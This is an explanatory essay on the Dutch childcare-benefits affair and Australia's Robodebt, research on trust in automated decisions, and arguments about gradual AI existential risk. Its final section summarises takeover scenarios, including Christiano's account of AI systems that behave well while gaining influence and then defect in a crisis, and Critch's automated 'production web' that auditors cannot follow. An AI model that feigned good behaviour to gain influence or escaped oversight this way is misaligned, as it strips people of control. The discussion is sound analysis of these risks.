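From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications to check. The model learned from past applications which features were associated with errors, and gave each new application a score between 0 and 1. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores but couldn't see why a score was high. The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the features included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The regulator also found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept records of a second nationality for 1.4 million Dutch citizens, and had used nationality in its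 searches for organised fraud. It called the use of nationality discriminatory.

A high score only led to a check, but under an all-or-nothing rule a parent who was checked could lose a full year's benefit over a small gap in the paperwork. Suppose 30% of files have such a gap, whatever the parent's nationality, and the authority checks 1% of Dutch citizens' files and 3% of other people's. It will then reclaim a full year's benefit from 3 in 1,000 Dutch citizens and 9 in 1,000 others. Each reclaim follows the rule, and an auditor who reviewed only those files would find a real gap in every one. The authority discriminates when it chooses which files to check, so the auditor would have to compare the groups to find the discrimination.

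Parents went to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law required the tax authority to reclaim everything. On 23 October 2019 the court reinterpreted the relevant provisions, which Parliament had not changed, and ruled that the authority could consider what parents had actually paid and whether a full reclaim was proportionate.

### How many parents the Dutch state has recognised

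More than 69,000 people applied for recognition as victims, and the government had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Each recognised parent gets at least 30,000 euros. Figures from the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, show that about 60% received the minimum and 40% more. The average payment was about 40,400 euros, so those who received more than the minimum got about 56,000 on average. The total was just over 1.7 billion euros, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

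Many of the parents are also claiming for further losses, such as a house or a business. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) reports more than 20,000 such claims by June 2026 and forecasts about 26,000. The government wants to settle them all by the end of 2027. It has moved parents out of the queue for one committee, which would have needed another ten to twenty years to get through their claims.

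The number of recognised parents may not match the number the authority wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister responsible, replied that this was incorrect. NRC had relied on records of letters the authority sent, and Palmen argued that these show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent answered it. Because the authority's records are incomplete, settling the question would mean reassessing every parent, which Palmen refuses to do because it would cause great anxiety and delay. Her reasons are understandable, but her refusal means that nobody will find out how far NRC was right.

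### Whether the decisions were correct

The two programmes look quite different under the four standards for a single decision:

| Standard | Robodebt | Dutch recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the rule | Yes, by the scheme's own rule | Yes, on the strict reading |
| The evidence supports it | No, if earnings varied | Often yes about a missing payment, but not about fraud |
| It has the best expected result for the operator | It seemed so, with projected savings of about a billion dollars | It seemed so, before compensation |
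| It is lawful | No | The highest court said so until October 2019 |

The first standard is the only one Robodebt clearly meets, and this is little to its credit, because any organisation can write a rule that its software will follow. The department argued that Robodebt also met the second. In 2018 it told the Ombudsman that averages were the best available evidence, and that it used them only when people hadn't provided anything better. But these recipients had reported their income every fortnight, unlike people who never file a tax return, whose income a tax office may reasonably estimate. And someone who didn't answer a letter years later might have moved house.

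The savings depended on the same mistake, because the planners treated a discrepancy between two records as a sign of a debt. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars.

So Robodebt is a poor example of individually correct decisions that do harm together, because it made the same mistake in hundreds of thousands of individual cases. Anyone who compared the woman's debt with her payslips would have seen that it was false, without knowing about any other case.

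The Dutch recoveries come closer. Before October 2019, a judge applying the law as the highest court read it would usually have upheld one. But the harm was still visible in single cases, since a family that has to repay 10,800 euros over a gap of 200 can tell that something is wrong without statistics. The legal standard itself was at fault, so checking more decisions against it would only have produced more approvals. The use of nationality, by contrast, was unlawful all along, and it did its harm through the pattern of checks, which no parent could see from her own file.

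The claim that "each decision was correct" is therefore misleading for both programmes. In Australia it was false by the standard that mattered most. In the Netherlands it was true for years by a legal standard that the court later abandoned, but the authority's use of nationality to choose whom to check was never correct.

### Who answered, and how

| | Robodebt | Dutch affair |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Morrison apologised as prime minister in June 2020; nobody resigned over it | The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021 |
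| Officials | Findings of misconduct against 12 and of corruption against two; no prosecutions | Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation |
| Courts and watchdogs | The Federal Court approved two settlements; the Ombudsman had cleared the scheme in 2017 | The Council of State admitted that it had kept to the strict reading too long; the data protection authority fined the tax authority |
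| Suppliers | The department paid the consultancy PwC for a report that it never received | No supplier had a central role |

Suppliers hardly appear in the table because both governments largely ran their own systems, so there was no long chain of companies that could blame one another. This made it easier to work out who had done what, but didn't lead to much punishment.

The Dutch cabinet resigned after the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") found in December 2020 that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, won the election two months after the resignation and formed a new cabinet in January 2022. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros over its use of nationality, a fine paid with public money that went back to the treasury.

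Australians have received most of their redress through a class action. The first settlement, in 2021, was worth 112 million dollars. The government also agreed to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The recipients' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, and the two sides then agreed on a new one. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved a further 475 million dollars on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people have registered, so the average payment will be about 3,800 dollars. Those who chose a fixed payment should get it by March 2027, but individually assessed payments won't start until the middle of 2028.

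Findings about individuals took longer. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) published its report with 57 recommendations and, in a sealed chapter, referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. It argued that an investigation was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. Its inspector later found that its head had mismanaged a conflict of interest, and a retired judge reconsidered the decision. A separate inquiry into public servants' conduct concluded in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct.

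In March 2026 the reopened investigation found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four: Morrison, former Human Services head Kathryn Campbell, the department's chief lawyer Annette Musolino, and Catherine Halbert of Social Services. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors can't use key admissions that witnesses were compelled to make to the investigators, so an inquiry's power to compel answers may make it harder to punish the people who give them.

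### The case against the people involved

Some readers of these inquiries will conclude that the software is a distraction, and that both programmes failed because particular people ignored clear warnings. A lot of evidence supports this view. The Royal Commission's report describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The Commission found that Human Services had avoided the Ombudsman's inconvenient questions, and that Social Services had given him a false account of how the plan had changed since the 2014 advice. The anti-corruption investigation concluded that if anyone had sought competent independent legal advice before the Cabinet committee met, the scheme would very probably not have gone ahead without a change in the law.

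In the Netherlands, a legal adviser at the benefits office wrote a memo in March 2017 saying that the office had acted wrongly towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same case later that year, but most parents still waited years for compensation.

On this reading there was no responsibility gap in either country. People knew, or could easily have found out, what the systems were doing, and had the power to stop them. This seems right about Robodebt from January 2017, when newspapers were reporting the problems and officials chose to defend the scheme.

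It fits the beginning of Robodebt less well. Both inquiries accepted that two of the officials who developed the plan honestly believed it only automated an existing practice. The Royal Commission suspected that Morrison might have deliberately avoided asking an obvious question. The later investigation accepted that he had relied on the departments' assurances, as ministers normally did. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio, in a season when Cabinet committee meetings lasted four to six hours each. This is the problem of many hands, since each reader took the earlier signatures to mean that somebody else had checked the law. In approving the first settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy said that the flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, but that proving they knew the scheme was unlawful was another matter. He thought one should usually choose a "stuff-up"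 over a conspiracy as the explanation.

This reading only partly fits the Dutch case. Officials ignored warnings there too, but parliament had passed the law and demanded toughness on fraud, and the highest court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule. An official who applied the rule in 2015 could cite a series of judgments that supported it. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, blamed all three branches of government.

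The software also mattered. If Human Services had kept reviewing 20,000 files a year by hand, the same dishonesty would have harmed far fewer people, and staff who contacted employers would have found many of the errors before anyone received a demand. To address the automation, the Royal Commission asked the government to consider a body to audit automated decisions, and to make the rules behind them available to independent experts. It also made recommendations about officials' conduct, such as requiring departments to attach any legal advice about a plan's lawfulness when they send the plan to Cabinet ministers. The government says it has made this change.

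The author of the ignored Dutch memo was Sandra Palmen, who is now the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents.

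## How trust erodes, and when it should

Robodebt and the Dutch recoveries gave people good reasons to trust their governments less. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't. She thinks rebuilding trust, which politicians usually promise to do when it is lost, is the wrong aim. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, would have been better off trusting him less. A fall in trust can be a loss, but it can also mean that people have corrected a mistake.

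### Relying, trusting and deserving trust

Someone who plans her morning around an alarm clock relies on it. If it fails, she may be annoyed, but the clock hasn't wronged her. Trust, unlike mere reliance, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", according to the philosopher Annette Baier, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most later philosophers for focusing on betrayal and ignoring the possibility of being let down, which seems to fit most automated decisions better. A householder whose insurer wrongly refuses her 250-dollar claim would probably feel let down by the insurer but merely annoyed with its weather feed.

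Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. Trustworthiness here means being competent and reliable in what one is trusted to do. Many philosophers also require the right motive, such as goodwill. On their view, an insurer that pays valid claims only because a regulator is watching is reliable but not trustworthy. The insurer's motive matters for how customers should feel about it, but they can judge how likely it is to be right when it refuses a claim from its competence and reliability alone.

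The engineers Lee and See applied these ideas to machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it misuse when people trust a system too much and rely on it where it fails, and disuse when people trust it too little and turn down help it could have given them.

Calibrated trust has to be specific to the kind of case. Suppose the claims agent is right about 99% of claims from cities but only 80% of claims from the countryside, where weather stations are far apart. If most claims come from cities, a clerk who knows only that the agent is right 95% of the time will trust it slightly too little on city claims and far too much on rural ones.

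The householder can also trust the agent, the insurer that uses it, and institutions in general to different degrees. In a 2026 survey on privacy, only 4% of Australians said they trusted AI companies, while government agencies were among the most trusted organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls* (2026). Someone who trusts an agency but not AI companies may not know that the agency uses an AI company's model.

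### How trust could fall without a scandal

Suppose the insurer with ten million claims a year refuses 500,000 of them, and 50,000 of these refusals are wrong. If it never gives reasons, claimants with valid claims get the same letter as claimants whose policies didn't cover the loss. All 500,000 then have some reason to suspect a mistake, ten times as many as have suffered one. Their suspicion will grow if an appeal only repeats the first answer, or if nobody on the helpline can open their file.

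Claimants also tell other people. If each of the 50,000 tells ten people, half a million people hear about a wrongful refusal each year, which is 2% of a country of 25 million. If the stories spread at random, about 18% of the country will have heard at least one after ten years. The insurer's error rate has stayed at 0.5%, but customers whose claims went smoothly rarely talk about them.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025) offers some support for this picture, based on over 15,000 responses collected in a year. People were least satisfied with how well services kept them informed, how clearly services explained their decisions, and what chances they had to give feedback. Those whose trust had fallen often blamed a bad personal experience, such as three months without income while an office processed a claim. However, the complaints in the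 report are mostly about delays, conflicting information and rude staff, which can also occur in an office that uses no software.

### How it could stay too high

The same insurer could also keep more trust than it deserves. If its rate of wrongful refusals rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, a customer who makes ten valid claims in her life still has about a 92% chance of never being wrongly refused, compared with 95% before. She can hardly tell from her own experience that anything has changed. A claimant who spends an extra five minutes on a request for photographs has even less reason to lose trust in the insurer. A job applicant rejected by four employers usually can't see that they all used the same vendor.

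People also draw the wrong conclusions from what they do see. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study which found that people expect the tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. They infer too much from its failures at tasks humans find easy and its successes at tasks humans find hard. A claims agent that writes a flawless legal letter may seem more reliable than it is at choosing a weather station, which is easy for a person with a map. If the customer learns that it chose the wrong station, she may conclude that it's useless at everything.

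### What people do after an algorithm makes a mistake

The best-known experiments on how people lose trust in algorithms are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were more likely to avoid it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human when both made the same mistake.

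MIT's *How we really judge AI* contrasts the 2015 paper with one from 2019, in which people preferred advice from AI to advice from humans. The two results are compatible, because someone can prefer an algorithm's advice until she sees the algorithm fail.

Trust in AI may also depend on the task. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, with an average effect of *d* = −0.50, or half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person rating a human gives a higher score than a random person rating an AI about 64% of the time. For example, a claimant might let software add up her receipts but want a person to consider why she missed a deadline.

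Across all contexts, the preference for humans is weaker. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average of *d* = −0.21, or about 56% by the same calculation. They think resistance to AI is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Both meta-analyses cover general attitudes to AI, so neither shows how much trust people lose after a mistake.

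For public services, how far people generalise from one mistake matters more. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, on subjects such as benefits and policing. When people learned that a government AI system had failed, they expected other AI systems to fail too, more than they expected other officials to fail after a human mistake. This seems to be because people see AI systems as very similar to one another.

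Longoni and colleagues call this overgeneralising, and often it is. A fault in a benefits calculator is weak evidence about a separate program that reads tax forms. But if two agencies use the same vendor's model, a failure at one is evidence about the other, and even models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes. Citizens rarely know which systems share a model, so they can't tell when they are generalising too much.

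### What restores trust

Most of the experiments on recovery use robots. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust while people worked with a robot on construction tasks. On a delivery task, average trust changed as follows:

| Event | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Before meeting the robot | 65.3 |
| It succeeds and shows a happy face | 76.5 |
| It fails | 57.0 |
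| It shows a sad face and apologises | 65.6 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 |

After the apology, trust recovered by 8.6 of the 19.5 points lost, or 44%. The robot failed again on a second task, and trust recovered by only 38% of the loss. These figures don't show how much trust would have recovered without an apology.

An explanation may also help restore trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot did something that broke the trust of 38 participants, then explained itself to some of them. Those who got an explanation ended with an average trust score of 7.89, close to where they had started, compared with 6.21 for the rest (p = 0.026). If the groups were equal in size, a random person who got the explanation had about a 71% chance of reporting more trust than a random person who didn't. That effect is fairly large, but with so few participants, the true effect could be much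 smaller.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as a robot's failures accumulate. A robot that breaks a promise also loses more trust than one that used a simpler way to repair it. An insurer that apologises by form letter for the same fault every month should probably expect its apologies to become less effective too.

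Having a second system catch an advisor's mistakes doesn't necessarily preserve trust. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) tested what happens to trust when a human advisor makes errors and an AI assistant intervenes, either on its own initiative or when asked. The errors lowered trust in the advisor, and neither kind of intervention significantly changed the size of the drop.

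It's troubling that apologies restore trust at all. The robot's sad face was no evidence that it would do better, and the experiment was designed so that it soon failed again. People who trusted the robot more after it apologized may have been less well calibrated. An explanation is more useful if it tells people when the system is likely to fail, but one that only soothes them could restore trust just as well.

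Giving people some control looks more promising. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An insurer could give a householder similar control by showing her which weather station its agent used and letting her correct the choice. Unlike an apology, this would also improve the decision.

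None of these experiments tested an appeals process or a named responsible person, but both could help claimants judge the system. An appeals process that overturns bad refusals and upholds good ones, with reasons, shows claimants something about how the insurer works. A named person helps if she can open the file and change the decision. If the insurer only prints the name of a clerk who has 90 seconds per file, claimants can blame the clerk but have no more reason to trust the decision.

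### What the surveys show

The table tracks trust in recent years using official survey figures from the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), the Australian Government's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust*, the Australian Public Service Commission, and Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*. The surveys word their questions differently, so only the changes along each row mean much.

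| Share of people who trust | Start | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government, countries in all three OECD surveys | 43.2% (2021) | 40.8% (2023) | 42.7% (2025) |
| National government, Australia | 38% (2021) | 46% (2023) | 51% (2025) |
| Parliament (lower house), Netherlands | 53.2% (2020) | 30.4% (2022) | 24.6% (2025) |
| Politicians, Netherlands | 39.7% (2020) | 23.8% (2022) | 21.2% (2025) |
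| Civil servants, Netherlands | 49.7% (2020) | 42.5% (2022) | 47.1% (2025) |

Australians' trust rose while a Royal Commission was exposing Robodebt in public. This doesn't show that the scheme was harmless to trust, because neither the OECD survey nor the Public Service Commission's survey measured trust before the scheme began. The OECD survey started in 2021, after Robodebt had ended, and the Public Service Commission's started in 2019, when the scheme had already been running for years.

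Government News' *Survey reveals most and least trusted public services* reports that 63% trusted Centrelink, the agency that sent the debt letters, in 2023. This was the lowest figure among 17 services, compared with 91% for the electoral commission. By 2025, Centrelink's ratings for trust, satisfaction or both had risen by more than five points. Even without Robodebt, an agency that has to refuse people money would probably be less popular than one that counts votes, so Robodebt may be only part of the explanation for the low figure.

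Trust in the Dutch government collapsed between 2020 and 2022. The cabinet resigned over the benefits affair in January 2021, but the pandemic took place in the same years, so the scandal may not be the only cause. *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic*, by Van der Heijden and Oberman, found that trust in the government fell from 69% to 29% in the first year and a half of the pandemic. A researcher quoted by DutchNews.nl (2022) thought that distrust first appeared during the pandemic and that the benefits affair magnified it.

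Other figures also suggest that the affair doesn't explain much of the decline. Tax officials made the wrongful demands, yet trust in civil servants has risen since 2022 while trust in politicians has fallen. In an OECD (2024) report, 72% of Dutch people expected fair treatment if they applied for a government benefit, compared with an average of 52% across the OECD.

However, national surveys could easily miss a loss of trust among the victims. The roughly 42,000 parents whom the Dutch state has recognised as victims are about 0.3% of people aged 15 and over. If all of them had lost all trust in the government, the national figure would have fallen by at most 0.3 percentage points. Robodebt's 500,000 victims are between 2% and 3% of Australian adults, so even if they had all lost trust completely, the drop would be easy to confuse with the effects of an election.

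A good study would compare how trust changed among people who got false debt letters and similar people who didn't, but no such study seems to exist for either programme. Braithwaite (2020), in *Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt*, argues that the government destroyed its own trustworthiness by ignoring warnings and making citizens disprove its claims. She makes a strong case that Australians had reason to trust the government less, but this doesn't show that they did. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The other cost of Robodebt* asserts that the scheme damaged trust in government, AI and the media, especially among those who depend most on benefits. This is plausible but still needs measuring.

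The OECD first asked people about government use of AI in 2025, so there is no trend yet in their views. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 35% of people weren't confident that government use of AI would achieve any of six good outcomes. More people expected better-tailored services (43%) than fair treatment (35%) or protection of their data (32%). People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but people in high-trust countries aren't consistently more optimistic than people elsewhere.

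There is no long-run evidence that automation has lowered trust in institutions. The surveys don't rule it out, because they can't separate the effect of software from the effects of inflation, elections and a pandemic.

### When losing trust is a harm

People who stop trusting an untrustworthy system are judging it more accurately. They may miss the security they used to feel, but the system's owner is to blame for that, and restoring the feeling without fixing the system would leave them exposed to the same errors. O'Neill says in the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* that misplaced trust is valuable mainly to people who want to deceive others.

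Distrust can take a lot of time even when it is accurate, because people have to check what they used to take for granted. Suppose a claimant can find any mistake in a decision in ten minutes, and her time is worth 24 dollars an hour. If all ten million claimants checked, they would spend 40 million dollars' worth of time to recover 12.5 million dollars in wrongful refusals. If only the 500,000 whose claims were refused checked, they would spend 2 million dollars' worth of time to recover the same amount. So it makes sense for claimants to distrust the refusals but not every decision the insurer makes.

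People can't check everything. Baier points out in *Trust and Antitrust* that she can't always guard her stamp collection, so she sometimes has to leave it with someone she trusts. People who hire an inspector still have to trust the inspector. O'Neill argues in a lecture at the University of Cambridge that every guarantee is incomplete, so at some point people have to trust.

Distrust causes a more serious loss when it spreads to institutions that don't deserve it. A second insurer of the same size might make almost no mistakes. If stories about the first insurer persuade 200,000 of the second insurer's customers not to file valid claims of 250 dollars each, those customers lose 50 million dollars, four times what the first insurer's wrongful refusals cost. The second insurer saves that money, so it has little reason to correct the impression unless customers start to leave.

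Braithwaite argues that citizens who see a government act without integrity keep their distance and cooperate less. She also argues that fearful benefit recipients may turn to undeclared work, which would hurt the tax system. Studies by Longoni and colleagues suggest that distrust can spread from one government AI system to another.

But distrust doesn't spread to everything. *Political crisis and social trust* (2024) found that Australians' trust in political institutions had declined markedly since 2007, but their trust in other people hadn't fallen overall. In the Netherlands, almost 80% of people had confidence in the judiciary and the police in late 2022, while only 25% had confidence in parliament, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low*. People evidently distinguish between institutions, at least when they know something about each one.

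Two insurers whose letters look the same are harder to tell apart. O'Neill thinks audits should support trust only by showing who deserves it, and that badly done audits have produced a lot of mistrust. A useful audit might have an independent reviewer check a random sample of each insurer's refusals, then publish how many the reviewer would overturn. This would probably raise trust in the careful insurer and lower it in the careless one, which would be good for the customers of both.

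## Whether such harms could add up to a catastrophe

Customers who learn that their insurer is careless can switch to another, and voters can remove a government that bills people for debts they don't owe. Some researchers fear that AI could gradually take such remedies away. Many tolerable harms might then add up to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. An economic depression that ruined a generation would not count if the next generation recovered.

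### Kasirzadeh's two kinds of existential risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that AI causes a catastrophe through one abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's factories and power stations to make more of them. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

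The accumulative pathway starts with local disruptions, such as a wave of convincing fake news. These spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and amplify one another. For instance, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance. Eventually society passes a threshold beyond which even a modest shock can cause it to collapse.

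Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people can no longer tell real evidence from fake. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. But an attack on that scale would be a disaster for any society, so the story doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed.

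A hypothetical example shows how a country could recover from one shock but not from a larger one. Suppose 10 serious problems arise each year, and the country's institutions can solve 12 a year when they have no backlog. Every 10 unsolved problems reduce that capacity by one. If a shock adds 15 problems at once, the institutions can still solve 10.5 a year, and they clear the backlog in about 15 years. If it adds 25, they can solve only 9.5 a year, so the backlog keeps growing. This happens whenever a shock adds more than 20 problems, because the institutions can then solve fewer than 10 a year.

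Suppose 11 problems arise each year instead of ten. In ordinary years the institutions still cope, so hardly anyone notices. But the threshold has fallen to ten, and the shock of 15, which the country would otherwise have survived, starts a decline.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show societies sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. If unsolved problems made voters angry, so that every ten problems raised the institutions' capacity by one, the country would recover from any shock. The outcome depends on which assumption is right, and nobody has measured this for a whole society.

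Jedlička is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram allows for temporary recoveries, and she lists the limits of corrective feedback as an open question. But he is right that her story contains almost no successful resistance. His own view isn't especially reassuring, since he thinks the expectation of advanced AI alone could cause upheaval, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

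Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is an awkward example, though, because the same connections helped distribute vaccines, and most economies recovered within a few years.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without a trigger. People would slowly become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. The argument has four main steps:

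1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's labour and consent.
2. AI removes this dependence step by step.
3. Each replacement is reasonable for whoever makes it.
4. The institutions together stop serving people, who can no longer regain control.

On the first step, Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore make most of their money by selling people things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The closest to an exception are "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and so can be less attentive to their citizens.

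Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI might eventually do that other work too, including decisions about investment, policing and law. It could also change which ideas survive. An ideology that ruined its followers used to lose ground as a result, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

The third step explains why people would let this happen. A company whose managers take a week over a decision loses business to one whose software takes a minute. A government that refuses to automate its army may fall behind its rivals. A lonely person may find an AI companion more patient than her friends. None of them wants humanity to lose influence, but each would be worse off by holding back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that people may welcome generally capable AI for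 its benefits, which would leave much of the risk management until society is already absorbing the technology.

The fourth step is the most contentious, because healthy institutions might correct unhealthy ones. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between institutions can just as easily do harm, for example when companies use the profits of automation to lobby against regulating it. A correction can also move the problem to another institution. If the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, their income comes from a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

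People might grow richer for a while as this happened but end up unable to afford necessities. Suppose a household spends 30% of its income on housing. Its income then doubles, but AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until housing costs ten times as much. Housing would then cost one and a half times the household's new income.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked. It would be a collective harm on the largest scale, and an auditor would find no faulty decision behind it.

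### What Christiano and Critch had argued earlier

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a related scenario in two parts in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part, machine learning makes organisations much better at pursuing goals they can measure. Police forces, for instance, reduce complaints by suppressing them. This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole society. For a time people notice the problem and improve the measures, but eventually this work becomes too complicated and they hand it to software as well. The software then pursues measurable goals of its own.

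In the second part, some AI systems come to seek influence. They behave well while that is the best way to gain it, then stop during a war or another crisis, when people can't recover from many automated systems failing at once. Like Kasirzadeh's pathway, this part has a trigger. Christiano presents both parts as results of a failure to build AI that does what its users intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think building such AI wouldn't be enough.

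In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse such a change. Once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost all of those acting in the world would be AIs that didn't want to go back.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put more weight on competition between companies. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a "production web" of automated companies in construction, materials, electricity and manufacturing. The companies trade with one another until they need nothing from humans. Goods become very cheap and the workers retire on generous terms, but auditors can't follow what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

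Critch tells several versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers in another, but the ending is the same because whichever company automates next gains a competitive advantage. He compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one person wanders off. Stopping one company or correcting one AI system might therefore achieve little.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the production web under "diffusion of responsibility" because no single organisation creates it. Its real example is the flash crash of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues extend this concern from companies to governments and culture, which mostly fail to keep up in the production web scenario.

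### Whether voters and courts would stop it

The most obvious objection to the first step is that people don't need economic power to have political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes this point in defence of a proposed legal status for AI agents, arguing that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The example of pensioners supports this objection. Most do little paid work, yet many democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, partly because they vote.

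Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while losing their effect. Politicians might rely on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out laws. A government with automated police would also be much harder to resist. Pensioners' votes count because officials and soldiers accept the result of an election, and at present they are all people who could refuse an order to ignore it. The objection is therefore strong while humans hold those jobs, but would weaken if AI systems replaced them.

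Oil states provide mixed evidence. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that governments should start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. It goes too far in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly prosperous, but their citizens have little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. This suggests a government's dependence on its people may matter more for creating democracy than for keeping it. But Norway still needs human workers, judges and soldiers, so its experience doesn't show what would happen without them.

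### Whether AI would help people resist

The production web is puzzling if its AI systems serve their users. A company's automated manager should warn the shareholders that the company is destroying their drinking water, and it should try to reach an agreement with the other companies, whose shareholders need water too. If it does neither, the problem seems to be an ordinary failure to make AI do what people want.

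A defender of the story could answer that consultation takes time. Each company's board might tell its automated manager to stop asking for approval because rivals had already done so. All the boards might prefer a slower pace, but none could slow down alone without falling behind, much like the drivers who all take Braess's shortcut. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI will do more to help competitors reach agreements or to speed up their competition. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could help, since they recommend AI delegates that could represent people's interests, but they say that nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

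Whom an AI system serves also matters. One that faithfully served the department behind Robodebt might have drafted better defences of the scheme. The people with false debts would have needed systems of their own, at least as capable as the department's, and a court willing to hear them.

### Whether past automation is a guide

Machines have been replacing human work for over two centuries, and wages in industrial countries have risen enormously. The usual reply is that earlier machines left people other work to do. Kulveit and colleagues also reproduce a simplified economic model in which wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising wages in the next few years would do little to refute the argument, and people who doubt it can fairly ask what evidence would count against it.

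A model in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) shows how much can depend on an assumption. It sets the human wage at

w = w₀e^(−λL),

where w₀ is the wage before automation, L is the share of labour that AI performs, and λ determines how quickly wages fall. If λ is 2 and AI does half the work, wages drop to 37% of their starting level. If λ is 0, they never drop. The formula describes a fall in wages but doesn't explain why one would happen.

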